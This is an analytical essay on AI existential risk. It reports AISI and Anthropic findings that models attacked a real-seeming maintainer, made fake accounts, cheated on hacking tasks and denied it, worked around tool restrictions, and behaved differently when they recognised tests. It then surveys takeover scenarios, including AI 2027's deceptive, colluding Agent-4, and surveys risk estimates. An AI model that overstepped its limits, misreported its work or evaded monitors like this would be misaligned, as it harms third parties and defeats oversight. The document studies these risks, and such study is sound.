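During the test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this for AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added clarifications that suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

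The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 in place. Yet when the researchers questioned it separately, with about four clarifications it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" lowered the attack rate sharply, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

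The facts about the victim had no visible effect on what Mythos 5 did, but an explicit prohibition mostly worked. Confusion about who was real doesn't easily explain this. Six of the seven models in one comparison also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between their answers and their actions depends partly on the wording of the question. Only three models showed it clearly when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

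Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". They catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly have such files. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. All 15 arguments favoured continuing the attack. Training may have rewarded any reasoning, sound or not, that let the model finish its task, but AISI lacks the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

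The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was a one-off.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
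| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's zero is the less reassuring of the two. The model did not attempt the attack mostly because it predicted failure, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might attempt it.

### Models that recognise tests

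The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

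Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of them. A treacherous turn would produce this pattern, but so could a model with no hidden plan. Signs of a test may trigger the behaviour it learned in safety training, which may not have generalised to other situations.

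Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were, and it might have attacked less often if it had believed that real people were involved. But models can also mistake real use for a test. OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. So even if a model behaved badly only because it thought it was in a simulation, it may think the same when the situation is real.

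Asking the models doesn't settle the matter either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Somewhat more encouragingly, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to sabotage safety research in tests, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

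### How long it takes to notice

Even a careful company can take months to find a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

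Monitoring software can also miss misconduct when a model's bad reasoning makes its actions look justified. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those earlier incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore be misled even by a model that isn't trying to mislead anyone.

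In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, milder cases on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and these cases were significantly less severe than the break-ins. They still matter because some of the behaviour occurred outside tests in which Claude was supposed to hack into systems.

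### What the incidents show about goals

These cases are good evidence that capable models sometimes pursue a narrow task in ways their developers did not intend, and continue even when they have information indicating that they should stop. Creating fake accounts is also a small example of acquiring resources as a means to an end.

They are much weaker evidence of a lasting desire for power. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, and nothing they report suggests a plan that extended beyond it. This also wasn't a treacherous turn, because the model misbehaved while people could still stop it and left a readable record of its reasoning.

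The missing safeguards limit what we can infer about ordinary use, since filters that block hacking would probably have stopped some of these actions in a released model. But a filter blocks actions without changing the model's dispositions, so testing without one reveals something about the model's goals that the filter would hide. All of AISI's scenarios were hacking exercises, and the same model might treat harm to strangers differently if it were running a shop.

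### Whether there would be many chances to step in

Critics of the case for existential risk often argue that a superintelligence could not destroy humanity without passing many points at which people could intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and piece it together from several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from people misusing AI.)

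Checkpoints for catching a dangerous AI aren't independent, because an AI that convincingly appeared aligned could pass all of them for the same reason. With five checkpoints that each had a 50% chance of working, all five would fail only about 3% of the time if they were independent, but closer to 50% of the time if the same deception could defeat them all.

As long as an AI needs human workers to make its chips, it has a reason to keep them alive and to behave well.

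How useful each checkpoint is depends on the speed of takeoff.

| Checkpoint | Takeoff in days | Takeoff over many years |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build it | Developers may pass this point without knowing | Several chances, if developers agree on what is dangerous |
| Controlling its energy and chips | It still needs people, but might pay or trick them | Control weakens as machines do more of the work |
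| Stopping short of a fully automated economy | The AI may act before this point | Each step is profitable and looks small |
| Keeping it away from weapons | Depends on the security already in place | Time to improve security, but armies may want AI in their weapons |
| Switching it off | Perhaps hours to notice and decide | More time, but a high cost once hospitals and banks rely on it |

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work after superintelligence arrives, because the AI could copy itself to other machines, break into military networks or persuade people to help. They are more hopeful about the earlier decision whether to build it, although developers would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. Their doubts are reasonable for a true superintelligence, but less so for the systems just before it, which might be dangerous and still fairly easy to switch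 off.

A fast takeoff could leave very little time to study those systems. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports on a white paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others. They describe a scenario in which a year's worth of advances happens in weeks, and warn that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. They also say that an explosion is far from certain, since a shortage of computing power or slow training runs could prevent one.

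AISI contained its July incident within an hour of discovery, but took another twelve weeks to publish an explanation of the model's behaviour. If a year's progress took four weeks, AI would advance by about three years' worth in those twelve weeks, and the explanation would describe a long-obsolete model. In a takeoff lasting a decade, people would have time to investigate, and the harder problem would be persuading the leading companies to stop selling a product that worked well nearly all the time.

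## Routes from loss of control to catastrophe

A dangerous AI that nobody stops in time would cause an existential catastrophe only if it ended humanity or permanently disempowered it. Since 2002, writers have classified the ways this could happen by their outcome, by what made the AI dangerous, by which failures must coincide, and by how capable the AI is.

### Classifying by outcome and by cause

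In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorts disasters by how they affect humanity's long-term potential. His benchmark is "posthumanity", a future civilisation that has developed far beyond present human limits.

| Category | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
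| Crunch | Human life goes on, but people never reach posthumanity | A world government permanently halts technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | Evolution wears away our core values |

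These categories don't distinguish causes. A superintelligence with faulty goals appears under both bangs and shrieks, because the same programming mistake could lead to either. They also have no obvious place for a future in which people live comfortably while machines make all the decisions. That future might be a crunch or a shriek, depending on what the machines go on to build.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous AIs by how and when they became dangerous. Someone may have made the AI dangerous on purpose or by mistake, something in its environment may have changed it, or it may have changed itself. Each of these can happen before or after deployment, which gives eight categories. For example, a hacker might reverse one sign in a deployed medical AI's objective, so that it tries to cause as many cancers as possible instead of curing them. This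 would be a deliberate change after deployment. If a cosmic ray flipped the same sign, the cause would be environmental.

The case for existential risk mostly concerns mistakes made before deployment, when training produces the wrong goals. But Yampolskiy lists the treacherous turn among the dangers that arise independently after deployment. The right category for the treacherous turn depends on whether an AI becomes dangerous when it acquires a bad goal or when it first acts on that goal.

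*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that the scheme covers every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely or damaging it is. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which used the scheme as the starting point for its own, gives the example of someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain. Someone who turned a superintelligence into a weapon after its release would belong in the same category.

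### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The disaster goes at the top, with the events that could cause it below, joined by logic gates. An AND gate requires all the events under it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself. Six conditions must all hold:

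- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Below these are OR gates. Containment, for example, fails if the developers never try it or if the AI escapes.

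The small tree below works in the same way. Its percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.

```
AI takes control from people for good (17%)
└── AND
    ├── The AI has dangerous goals (50%)
    ├── The AI gains control of important systems (68%)
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── It escapes from confinement (20%)
    │       ├── Its owners give it control (50%)
    │       └── It only gives advice, but people always follow it (20%)
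    └── People cannot take control back (50%)
```

If the three events under the OR gate are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 68%. The AND gate multiplies this by the other two probabilities, giving 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.5, or 17%. Perfect confinement would prevent escape but lower the total only to 15%, because the owners might still hand over control. Training that halved the chance of dangerous goals would lower it to 8.5%.

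Like the checkpoints for catching a dangerous AI, these events may not be independent. If the AI's convincing good behaviour leads people both to give it control and to follow its advice, the 68% figure is too high.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of them were too uncertain. They marked some of the tree's logic gates "AND/OR?" where they did not know whether one safety measure would be enough. They also left out AI that becomes dangerous without improving itself, and assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing analyses of AI catastrophe are still difficult to use for practical decisions, such as which safeguards to fund first.

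### Many scenarios instead of one

The possibilities under the OR gate come from Kaj Sotala, who thinks people have focused too much on a single story in which a superintelligence escapes from a laboratory and takes over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that each added detail makes such a story less likely. But if A, B and C could each lead to disaster, doubting A gives us little reason to think we are safe.

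Sotala builds scenarios by combining answers to several questions, such as how the AI gains its freedom, how many AIs there are, and how strong an AI must be before it turns on people. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak, misaligned systems each expect a stronger rival to appear soon. They rebel early, knowing they will probably fail, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

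These AIs need only what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, which is enough capability to threaten a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. People could recover from such a catastrophe, though the turmoil might make a later AI disaster harder to prevent. The approach does not indicate how likely any of the combinations is.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort several dozen scenarios by the AI's level of ability and by whose actions cause the disaster. Narrow AI is good at a few tasks and depends on people, so its dangers include accidents and deliberate misuse. Young AI is slightly more capable than people and has to fight for its survival. Mature AI already runs the world. One danger is that, once everyone depends on it, it stops working because of a technical fault or a philosophical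 problem it can't resolve.

The classification places the expected peak of danger between the first self-improving AI and the moment AI gains global power. It counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment in a civilisation that otherwise thrives.

### A decisive takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides the routes to catastrophe into two types. Under the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer recover from a shock.

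Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a detailed decisive scenario. (2027 was their most likely year for the key events when they published it, though their median dates were later.) A fictional American company relies on an AI called Agent-4 to do its research. In the "race" ending:

1. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.
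2. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Soon 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are at work, and senior officials rely on its advice.
3. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up zones where AI runs the factories and few rules apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.
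4. In 2029, the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one. It is supposed to serve everyone, but it serves the goals of the AIs that designed it.
5. In 2030, this AI finds that people are in the way of its expanding factories, and kills them with biological weapons.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of keeping control. They lose it more than two years before the killing starts, through a series of decisions that each look sensible. The scenario's summary stresses that people give the AI its autonomy voluntarily.

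In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Investigators cut off communication between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict the future accurately, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but a story this specific almost certainly won't come true as written. If it had ten turning points, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence would be about 11% likely. The general route could still happen even if many of the details were different. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two strong competitors only a month behind, which is closer to how the industry looked at the start of that year.

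### Losing control gradually

Kasirzadeh's accumulative route starts with harms that people usually class as social rather than existential. Fake news might weaken trust in elections, for example, while automated cyberattacks weaken banks and mass surveillance makes citizens distrust their government. A recession that a healthy society would have survived could then cause an irreversible collapse.

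*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another gradual route, which requires neither a collapse nor an AI that plots against people. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and so function badly if they neglect people too much. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and most of that income is spent on what people want.

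If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, whose work it no longer needs. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of more automation, so people who lose economic influence will find it harder to keep political influence.

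Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people account for 95% of spending and AI-run businesses for 5%. If human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%, after forty years people will spend more than twice as much as they did at the start, but their share of the total will be less than 3%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

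This route needs fewer premises than a decisive takeover. Even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, people could still collectively lose control. An aligned AI might warn its owner that this was happening, but an owner who acted on the warning would fall behind if competitors didn't do the same.

It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. If the machines still obey their owners, power remains with some people, who could in principle change course. The result might be rule by a small elite, which is a different disaster from everyone losing power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee it effectively. If so, the owners would have only nominal control.

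*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts and notes that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a problem for Kasirzadeh's route, because a collapsing society might struggle to keep making advanced chips. It is more plausible on the route Kulveit and colleagues describe, where the economy may be booming.

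### From intelligence to power

Luuk argues that an agent's effect on the world depends on its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. A brilliant strategist locked in a cell, for example, has very little power. Because physical experiments take time, an AI could take over quickly only if it already had enough knowledge and easy access to something dangerous, or if digital actions alone were enough.

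Rules about who may authorise an action can also slow a superintelligence down. In one of Luuk's simulations of a digital field, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps needed time-consuming authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. The simulation assumes that a superintelligence waits as long as anyone else for permission, but it might be able to persuade people to grant permission sooner.

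In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly that change will be slow. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" is not meant to belittle AI. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell illustrates these with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and law firms in general adopting that tool (diffusion). According to a summary of the essay, they think diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do where mistakes are dangerous.

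They therefore deny that a more capable AI automatically becomes a more powerful one. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains that they think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, which determine how much power AI gets. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) similarly criticises writers who treat advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

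*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI may still differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. The average speed of adoption is also a poor guide to the decisive route, which needs only a few organisations to move quickly. In *AI 2027*, one company and two armed forces are enough at first, and most hospitals and law firms could still be using old software. Slow adoption is more reassuring about gradual disempowerment because it gives people more time to notice and respond, but it does not by itself change the outcome.

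Defenders of the case for risk also say that an AI could make up for its lack of a body and an army by running as many copies. Agent-4's 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, which amounts to 18 million years of research each year. Speed doesn't shorten a three-month laboratory test, but many copies could plan thousands of tests to run at the same time, whereas Luuk's simulated agent tests one idea at a time. The copies would still need laboratories, and people or robots to work in them.

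An AI might get that help by persuading or paying people. Agent-5 directs its human construction workers through phones and glasses, and they are happy with their high salaries. Companies routinely hire strangers for physical work, so an AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion to do the same. It would be much harder to get people to cooperate if they knew the purpose of the work, or to hide that purpose from all of them for years.

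The least speculative reply is that people may already have given the AI the access it needs. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI in charge of a power grid or a military network would have power because of its position, however it got there. Sotala adds that an AI officially limited to giving advice could still be in control if it had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

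Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and answer that institutions should refuse to give AI such positions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether institutions will be that careful when a rival company or country is not. Luuk's argument makes a sudden takeover through new physical technology less plausible, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that already controls important systems.

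### Why extinction is a stronger claim

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. They stress that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, because people live across the world in very different circumstances and some might survive and adapt. A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

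A deliberate extinction therefore needs at least three premises that disempowerment does not:

- The AI has a reason to kill everyone. Once it is firmly in control, people may be little threat to it, and keeping some of them alive would take a tiny share of its resources. Even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them.
- It can reach everyone, including people in remote places who are prepared for disaster.
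- It can manage without human workers, or does not care what happens to it afterwards.

The order of events in *AI 2027* makes all three easier to satisfy. The AI first builds a robot economy that can replace human workers, then uses drones to find the survivors. It wants the land people occupy and cares too little about them to leave them any. An AI that had already taken control could also spend years hunting for survivors, while one that attacked when people were still in charge might get only one chance.

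On the gradual route, humans could go extinct without anyone intending to kill them. If AI-run businesses kept outbidding people for energy and farmland, there might eventually be too little left for people to live on. Everyone would die only if no person or AI with influence set aside even a small reserve for people. Permanent disempowerment could happen even if people kept enough to live on, so those who count it as an existential catastrophe can accept the case for risk even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

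## Putting the premises together and estimating the risk

An AI takeover that ends in an existential catastrophe requires all the premises of the argument to hold together. In 2021 Carlsmith tried to calculate how likely that was. He considered the period up to 2070, gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

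He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first premise, that people can build AI capable and strategic enough to be dangerous, now looks close to certain, because AI is already far more capable than it was in 2021 and more than forty years of the period remain. Setting that premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the total to about 8%. The rise is modest because Carlsmith already thought the premise more likely than not.

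The last column of the table shows what the total would be if one more premise became certain as well.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability in 2021 | Total if this premise were certain too |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and has dangerous abilities | 65% | 8% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 10% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20% |
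| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 12% |
| Their power-seeking grows until roughly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 8% |

The two premises at 40% have the most room to rise. If both were certain, the total would be 49%. Small changes to several premises can also have a large effect. Raising each of the four middle premises by ten percentage points gives 16%, and lowering each by ten gives 3%. Two people who disagree only slightly about every step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of five.

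The 8% is also correct only if the later probabilities stay the same when the first one changes. Carlsmith chose them for machines that might arrive at any time before 2070. If such machines arrive within a few years, researchers will have had much less time to work on alignment, so the probabilities of the third and fifth premises may need to be higher. On the other hand, Anthropic's success in training models to stop blackmailing is a reason to lower the third.

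### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each of four steps toward catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true figure is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is about 21%. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, because each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard.

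Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, hesitates to give any stage more than 90%, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Ten stages at 90% multiply to only 35%. The same method can make the risk look large if the stages are things that must go right. If safety requires five safeguards and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 33%. If the two approaches produce very different estimates of the risk, at least one of the probabilities is inaccurate.

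Carlsmith's estimate also covers only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power. People could lose control gradually to AI that obeys its owners, or someone could use AI to build a terrible weapon. These other routes raise the total risk. If power-seeking AI poses an 8% risk and the other routes together pose an independent 5% risk, the combined risk is 1 − (0.92 × 0.95), or about 13%.

A vivid story such as *AI 2027* can cause the opposite error by leaving readers with a higher estimate than such a specific sequence of events can support. Broad premises avoid much of this problem. Carlsmith's fourth premise, for example, covers any way of doing a trillion dollars of damage.

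### Surveys of AI researchers

Another approach is to ask AI researchers. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. A different group of respondents was asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys therefore mean very little.

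Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such questions draw attention to speculative scenarios and away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Researchers at University College London instead put an open-ended question to more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. Their results, which Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggested that the existential threat is not a general concern in the field.

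The two results are compatible. A researcher might mention misinformation or job losses when asked an open question, then answer "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction. Answers to the open question show what people think about most, which may not be what they consider worst. But the AI Impacts question requires a number even from people who have hardly thought about the subject, and 5% is a convenient answer for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but isn't sure.

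Researchers' views on policy may have moved further. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the risk at 2% might want to slow down, and so might someone mainly worried about jobs.

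Risk estimates can depend even more on who is surveyed than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after they attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already, and these respondents had just heard the case for worrying.

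### Individual estimates from autumn 2026

Several well-informed people gave estimates in the autumn of 2026. In a video collected by the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more. He called that risk "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

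Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. His reasoning closely follows the premises. Automated research might produce superintelligence soon after it begins, and developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control.

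Ten weeks later, his one-year estimate of the risk of AI takeover had more than doubled, to about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He also put the odds of takeover within three years near 50%, assuming the laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
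|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 figures, with the first premise certain | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | Up to 2070 | 8% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| Harvard event, March 2026 (median) | The same, if development is unimpeded | None given | 70% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
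| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if laboratories take no proactive steps | 3 years | Near 50% |

Few of these figures are directly comparable. Christiano's 15% and 50%, for instance, differ partly because the 15% allows for the possibility that people act. If the three-year risk were 50% without action and 5% with it, and the chance of action were 70%, the overall risk would be about 19%. His view may therefore have changed by less than the 35-point difference between his two figures.

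In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same week, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Dividing his 10% takeover risk by one third gives roughly a 30% chance of takeover once such a system exists, though the two forecasts may rest on different assumptions. This is still far above the 8% that Carlsmith's 2021 numbers give once dangerous AI is feasible, partly because Christiano is considering a more powerful system that arrives sooner. He also thinks no single approach to alignment now has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

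Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is somewhat less alarmed about 2027 and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Mowshowitz also distinguishes that point from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. These events come years apart in *AI 2027*, so a person could consistently give each one a quite different probability of happening in the same year.

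Sceptics tend to describe the risk in words rather than give a probability. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who in 2024 called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and doubted that a superintelligence would fail to care about human values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks developers can manage the dangers through gradual improvement and countermeasures. MIRI, at the other extreme, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause extinction. If people who consider the risk negligible rarely give a percentage, the published percentages will be skewed upward.

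### What the numbers are worth

Nobody can build up a track record of estimating the risk of human extinction, as weather forecasters can with rain. Forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so they can tell whether their probabilities are accurate by checking, for example, that it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance.

Even one-year forecasts of a takeover are hard to test when nothing happens. Suppose you consider Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% equally credible. After a year without a takeover, the weight you give Christiano's view should fall only from 50% to 47%, because a 10% forecast also implies a 90% chance of no takeover. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as how much AI speeds up research, are easier to check, but someone could be right about those and wrong about whether AI will seek power.

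The estimates also change quickly. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. It also quotes a 2024 remark in which he put the existential threat above 50%. Christiano acknowledges this kind of instability. He says his figures communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that would make them precise.

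Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object that such figures make guesses look objective and the people who offer them look like experts. The academic literature they reviewed gives some support to this objection, since its estimates vary widely even after peer review. One paper in their sample speculates that progress in language agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, while another argues that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

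People who refuse to give a number still have to decide how seriously to take the risk. "Unlikely" could mean 20% to one person and one in a million to another, and those would justify very different amounts of caution. A percentage at least makes the disagreement visible. It is most useful when the person giving it specifies the event, the period and the assumptions, and lists the premises used to reach it.

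For some decisions, a rough figure is enough. The mathematician Tim Gowers is unsure how worried to be about extinction, but he points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on the value of enormous future populations. The argument still requires some reason to think that a particular action would lower the risk by that much, which is often harder to find than a reason to think the risk exists.

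### Whether the case distracts from present harms

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, including biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument, according to which such talk inflates investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer it toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet.

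Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of doom. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

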